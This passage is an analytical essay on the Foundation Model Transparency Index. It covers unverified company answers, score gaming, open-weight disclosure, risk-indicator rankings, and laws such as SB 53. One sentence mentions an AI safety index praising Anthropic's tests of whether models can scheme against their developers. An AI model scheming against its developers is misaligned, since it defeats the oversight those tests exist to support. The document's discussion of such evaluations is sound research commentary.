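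This matters more now because the average gain after company feedback had grown to 9.71 points by 2025. Wan and colleagues explain that a few of the changes came from applying the criteria more consistently across companies. The criticism about missing totals no longer applies, but readers cannot tell from an average whether a given company earned its extra points with new facts or a better argument.

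### A measure of models or of companies

Bommasani and colleagues take what they call an "expansive" view of transparency, which covers more than the model itself. They say they included distribution and use because that is where AI affects society most directly. Someone harmed by a chatbot may care more about how to complain than about the model's architecture. The disagreement is therefore mostly about whom transparency is for, which no scoring rule can settle.

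Lambert, who defines transparency as "openness in good faith", thought the team had chosen a definition that suits technology companies. But Lambert also credited Shayne Longpre, one of the index's authors, for acknowledging in private that the method had flaws. According to Lambert, the team had preferred to do something about transparency despite those flaws.

The team has since moved closer to the critics' description of what the index measures. Wan and colleagues present it as a measure of AI companies' transparency, and they added questions about internal organisation and future plans. They also exclude developers that are not companies because, they say, their practices differ from businesses' practices. They describe this as continuing an earlier policy, not as a response to the critics. The 2023 team had also set out to score only companies, and it included BLOOMZ as Hugging Face's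 flagship model. Still, a volunteer collaboration is now less likely to lose points for lacking a customer appeals process.

### Whether open developers disclose more

In 2023 the three developers with open weights averaged 51 points and the seven with closed models averaged 31. The critics argued that open models had led despite the bias against them, and that this showed how secretive the closed developers were. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* advised policymakers who care about transparency to be hesitant about rules that would make open models much harder to build.

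The 2025 scores make the connection look weaker. The five companies with open weights averaged 50 and the eight with closed models averaged 35, but IBM and AI21 Labs account for the whole lead. The other three open companies, Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba, averaged 30, below the closed average. The median score was 37 for closed companies and 32 for open ones. Writer, which keeps its weights closed, came second with 72.

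DeepSeek and Alibaba did not write their own reports, which probably lowered their scores. Among the seven companies that did, open-weight developers averaged 64 and the others 47. Among the six that did not, open-weight developers averaged 29 and the others 23. Both groups are very small, and without IBM, the open-weight lead in the first group shrinks from 17 points to about two.

Weights reveal little about how a developer produced them. Anyone who downloads a model can see its size and structure and test its behaviour, but cannot work out who labelled the data or how much energy the training used. Two of the three open developers in 2023, Hugging Face and Stability AI, had also released their training data. The three averaged 53% of the upstream points, compared with 9% for the closed developers. Mozilla's survey found that later open-weight models have often come without such information.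 Meta's score fell sharply in 2025, although it still released its weights.

None of this refutes the critics, who asked for open data and open evaluations as well as open weights. A company that releases only the weights meets only a small part of their standard. The 2025 scores suggest that governments and customers should not treat downloadable weights as proof of general transparency. The scores cannot show how a fully open project would compare with the companies, because the research groups most likely to release everything are no longer eligible for a score.

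## The objection that points reward unverified paperwork over safety information

Outsiders can test some of a developer's claims about a model if they can download its weights, but most points in the index are for written answers, which are harder to test. This leaves the index open to the objections that nobody checks whether the answers are true, that a company can raise its score by assigning enough staff to the paperwork, and that information about a model's dangers earns no more points than information about upcoming products.

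The 2023 critics, whose post EleutherAI hosts, worried most that the index rewarded paperwork. They invoked Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it, and called the index a mostly "pay-to-win" game. They argued that a company could score well by hiring people to write about every item on the list, whether or not it took any of them seriously. They expected this to favour large companies over new competitors and independent researchers. They also said a company could have scored 82 in 2023 just by copying what at least one other company already did on each question. "The Foundation Model Transparency Index" had itself warned that companies might turn transparency into a game, and the critics accused the index's creators of ignoring that warning.

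These critics valued safety research for its own sake, but their comparison with a gun company's pamphlets suggests that they did not regard writing about possible harm as transparency at all. Someone who wants risk information to earn more points has a different complaint, and would change the index in the opposite direction from these critics.

### Answers that nobody checks

The scorers judge whether an answer is specific enough, not whether it is true. The effect is easiest to see in IBM's answers, because they earned 95 points and Stanford CRFM published them beside the scoring rules.

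Some of IBM's figures are consistent with one another. IBM says it trained the 8-billion-weight version of its Granite model on 12 trillion tokens, using about 566 billion trillion calculations. The rule of thumb of six calculations per weight per token gives 576 billion trillion, a difference of less than 2%. IBM's energy and carbon emissions figures also follow from the chip-hours it reports.

The training time is harder to reconcile. IBM says it trained the model on 768 chips over 120 days, using 832,102 chip-hours. But 768 chips running continuously would use that many chip-hours in about 45 days, and about 2.2 million in 120 days. There may be an innocent explanation, such as long pauses in training, but IBM does not give one in its answers on training. It still received every point for computing power.

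IBM also earned three points by stating that it had acquired no new human-generated data. In the same report, it lists the data-labelling company Scale among its licensed sources and describes a training stage based on human preferences. The statement could still be true if, for instance, Scale supplied existing data. But the index's instructions mention Scale as a possible source of new human data, and the scorers' published reasons do not address the question.

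In the index's defence, outsiders can find these problems only because the answers are detailed and the team publishes every mark with a reason. They could not have checked a vague statement about "significant computing resources". Publishing the marks and reasons also matters because readers have to trust the scorers. The Stanford centre that runs the index and its parent institute have partnerships with Google and IBM, which Wan and colleagues disclose and say did not affect the results.

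### Points for having nothing to disclose

Under the 2025 rules, a company can earn some points by explaining that it lacks the requested information. IBM earned at least 13 of its 95 points by stating that it had nothing to disclose or could not disclose the information.

This leads to odd results on usage data. IBM earned four of the five points, three of them for saying that it had no access to such data. Writer earned all five, though it also said that it lacked information about how customers used its models. Anthropic earned three, although it had published findings from a million user conversations and Wan and colleagues call it a leader in this area. A reader who wants to know how people use AI would learn much more from Anthropic, even if it is reasonable not to penalize companies for failing to disclose what they do not know.

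The most questionable case concerns mitigations, the steps a developer takes to reduce a model's risks. One indicator asks for test results from before and after these steps. IBM replied that it does not measure risk beforehand, because its tests are unsuitable for a model at that stage. Under the rules, a company also earns the point if it says it takes no such steps, and the scorers gave IBM the point on that basis, even though IBM had said two answers earlier that it does take them. Wan and colleagues then list IBM, Anthropic and OpenAI as the only three companies that disclose how well their mitigations work.

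The scorers do not accept every answer of this kind. IBM got no credit for admitting that it had not measured the overlap between its training data and its test questions. It also got no point for saying it lacked the usage data to identify its largest business customers, because the scorers reasoned that it could have ranked them by revenue.

The 2025 rules are also stricter about general statements. They no longer give credit for describing a capability as "text generation". Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* gives a similar example. OpenAI wrote that it trained o3 on public information, material from partners, and information from users and human trainers, and it scored zero on the question about how it acquires data. IBM earned the point with a short numbered list of methods. Vague statements therefore earn less than the critics feared, but a company can still earn points for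 specific statements without supplying evidence for them.

### How far effort raises a score

For 2025, the team gave companies a sample answer for each indicator. Wan and colleagues report that almost every IBM answer follows the sample's format. In some cases the wording also matches, as in the lists of risks, which both begin "We consider the following risks when developing and evaluating the model". Goodhart's law would predict roughly this. The similarity is not necessarily bad, because answers in a standard format are easier to compare, and IBM filled in the format with its own figures.

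Better evidence comes from the 29-point gap between the companies that wrote their own reports and those that did not. On the six indicators that a report cannot affect, the second group earned 76% as many points as the first. At that ratio, the second group would have averaged about 41 points on the whole index instead of 25. By this estimate, 13 points of the gap come from the second group being less open in general, and 16 from not writing a report. The estimate is rough because it relies on only six indicators, but it suggests that both factors matter.

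The gap between companies that wrote reports and those that did not is widest in the upstream domain, where outsiders can find the least information. Companies without reports earned only about a quarter as many points there as those with reports, compared with over half in the other two domains. On 59% of the upstream indicators, no company without a report earned a point. Even limited engagement may raise scores. Anthropic and DeepSeek, which did not write reports but did respond to their first scores, averaged 39 points, while the other four companies without reports averaged 18.

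However, the richest companies have not scored highest. Writer and AI21 Labs are far smaller than Google, Amazon and Meta, and both outscored all three by at least 25 points. The final scores of the six companies that Wan and colleagues class as established technology firms averaged 41 points, and those of the seven startups averaged 40. Companies had four weeks to write a report, with up to two more on request, which is a real burden but a small one for a firm like Microsoft. The "pay-to-win" criticism is therefore only half right. Effort does raise scores, but willingness to answer seems to matter more than staff size.

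### What happens if only risk information counts

The index has five indicators on risks and five on mitigations. They cover, for example, whether a developer lists the risks it considered, publishes test results and explains how it protects the model from theft. The table ranks companies on these ten indicators alone, using the percentages that Wan and colleagues report for each subject.

| Developer | Overall rank | Risks (out of 5) | Mitigations (out of 5) | Total (out of 10) | New rank |
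|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 1 | 5 | 4 | 9 | 1 |
| Anthropic | 4 | 3 | 4 | 7 | Joint 2 |
| OpenAI | 7 | 3 | 4 | 7 | Joint 2 |
| AI21 Labs | 3 | 3 | 3 | 6 | 4 |
| Amazon | 6 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Writer | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Google | 5 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 7 |

DeepSeek earned two points, Meta and Mistral one each, and Alibaba, Midjourney and xAI none. IBM would still lead with eight points if it lost the questionable one on mitigations.

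OpenAI gains the most, rising from seventh to joint second, and Writer falls from second to sixth. The result does not depend much on the choice of these ten indicators. Adding the 12 indicators on monitoring after release and on safeguards in finished products puts OpenAI second alone, with 17 points out of 22, behind IBM with 21.

Changing the weights within the full index would make less difference. If each of the ten indicators counted double, OpenAI would still be seventh, and it would overtake Google only if they counted triple. The weighting objection is therefore strongest for readers who care almost only about risk.

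Most companies disclose very little safety information. Nine of the 13 listed the risks they had considered, but only AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI published risk test results when they released their models. Only IBM gave outsiders the means to repeat its risk tests, while nine companies earned a point for publishing a roadmap of future models or products. Wan and colleagues suggest that good capability results help sell a model, while risk results could expose a company to lawsuits.

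IBM received full marks on risk despite weaknesses in its answers, a further problem that changing the scoring weights would not fix. Its list covers seven risks, including violence, discrimination and leaks of personal information, but does not mention biological weapons or cyberattacks, which are both in the index's sample answer. IBM measured the seven risks with a test it had developed itself, and it reported results for Granite 3.0, although its flagship was Granite 3.3.

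IBM's list may be reasonable for a small model sold to businesses. But Anthropic earned only three of the five risk points, even though Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) praises Anthropic's tests of whether models can do AI research by themselves or scheme against their developers. Judging by the marks, Anthropic and OpenAI both lost points for not releasing the code and prompts behind their risk tests, and for not fully disclosing the terms on which outsiders tested their models before release. Releasing code and prompts is easier for tests of offensive language than for tests of whether a model can help with weapons, because publishing the weapons tests could be dangerous.

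### Comparing disclosure with safety practice

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, grades what companies do about safety. Its *AI Safety Index* (2025), the edition closest in time to the 2025 transparency scores, ranked Anthropic first, OpenAI second and Google DeepMind third. The same three led on transparency among the seven companies that both indexes covered, although Google scored higher than OpenAI. On the transparency index's ten risk and mitigation indicators, OpenAI scored higher than Google, as it did on safety. The safety index did not grade IBM, Writer or AI21 Labs, the three most transparent companies, so it cannot show whether they are also careful.

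The two indexes agree more than the objection suggests, but a company can be open about poor practices. In the summer 2026 edition of its index, the Future of Life Institute urged Anthropic to reverse its retreat from earlier commitments to pause development. It also urged OpenAI to end its leaders' power to override its safety advisory group. Neither change would necessarily affect a transparency score. A company that states it has no risk thresholds, the levels of danger at which it would delay a release, can still earn the transparency index's point on them.

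That rule makes sense for a transparency index, because customers and regulators would want to know if a company has no thresholds. But it means that a high score is not a sign of safety.

### Who could verify the answers

Outside evaluators can test how a model behaves. Five companies disclosed to the index whom they had hired to assess risks, but the public may see little of what those evaluators find. IBM pays two security firms to attack some of its models before release, and both report directly to IBM. Two other organizations tested Granite early for their public rankings, and IBM could decide not to publish the results. The Decoder quotes METR, an independent evaluator, as saying that testing a model's capabilities before release is not enough to manage its risks. Behavioural tests also cannot show how much energy training used or who labelled the data.

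Auditors could check facts like these if a company opened its records to them. IBM gave the firm Schellman direct access to its training data for an audit against an international standard for managing AI. The Future of Life Institute credits Anthropic with committing to third-party audits in its safety framework. The public will learn more from such audits if companies publish the findings.

Legal duties are harder to ignore, though the EU's AI Act requires developers to publish little beyond a summary of their training data. The index's 2025 questions on data follow the categories in the official template for this summary, and Wan and colleagues expect the requirement to raise future scores. A code of practice sets out how developers can comply with the Act, but it only encourages them to consider publishing the rest of their documentation. Seven of the 13 companies had signed the code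 in full by the 2025 edition, and xAI had signed part of it. Penalties for breaking the rules were due to begin on 2 August 2026.

Rishi Bommasani, who helps lead the index, was one of the code's 13 authors, as Wan and colleagues disclose. Bommasani was also the first-named author of the report that proposed the approach behind SB 53, California's law on advanced AI. Similarities between the index and these rules are therefore weak evidence that independent experts agree on what companies should disclose.

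SB 53, passed in 2025, requires developers of the most advanced models to publish how they manage serious risks. It also forbids them to make materially false statements about catastrophic risk, so a misleading disclosure on that subject could have legal consequences that a misleading answer to the index would not. Companies are publishing more about their procedures in response to such laws. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, for example, has chapters on model reporting and outside expert advice.

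*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, explains that California's law relies on companies to design their own safety practices and lets government bodies verify what the companies say. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks. Verification is the less developed part of the approach. The report says that California still needs to build its capacity to evaluate AI systems and make sure that companies tell the government enough about serious incidents.
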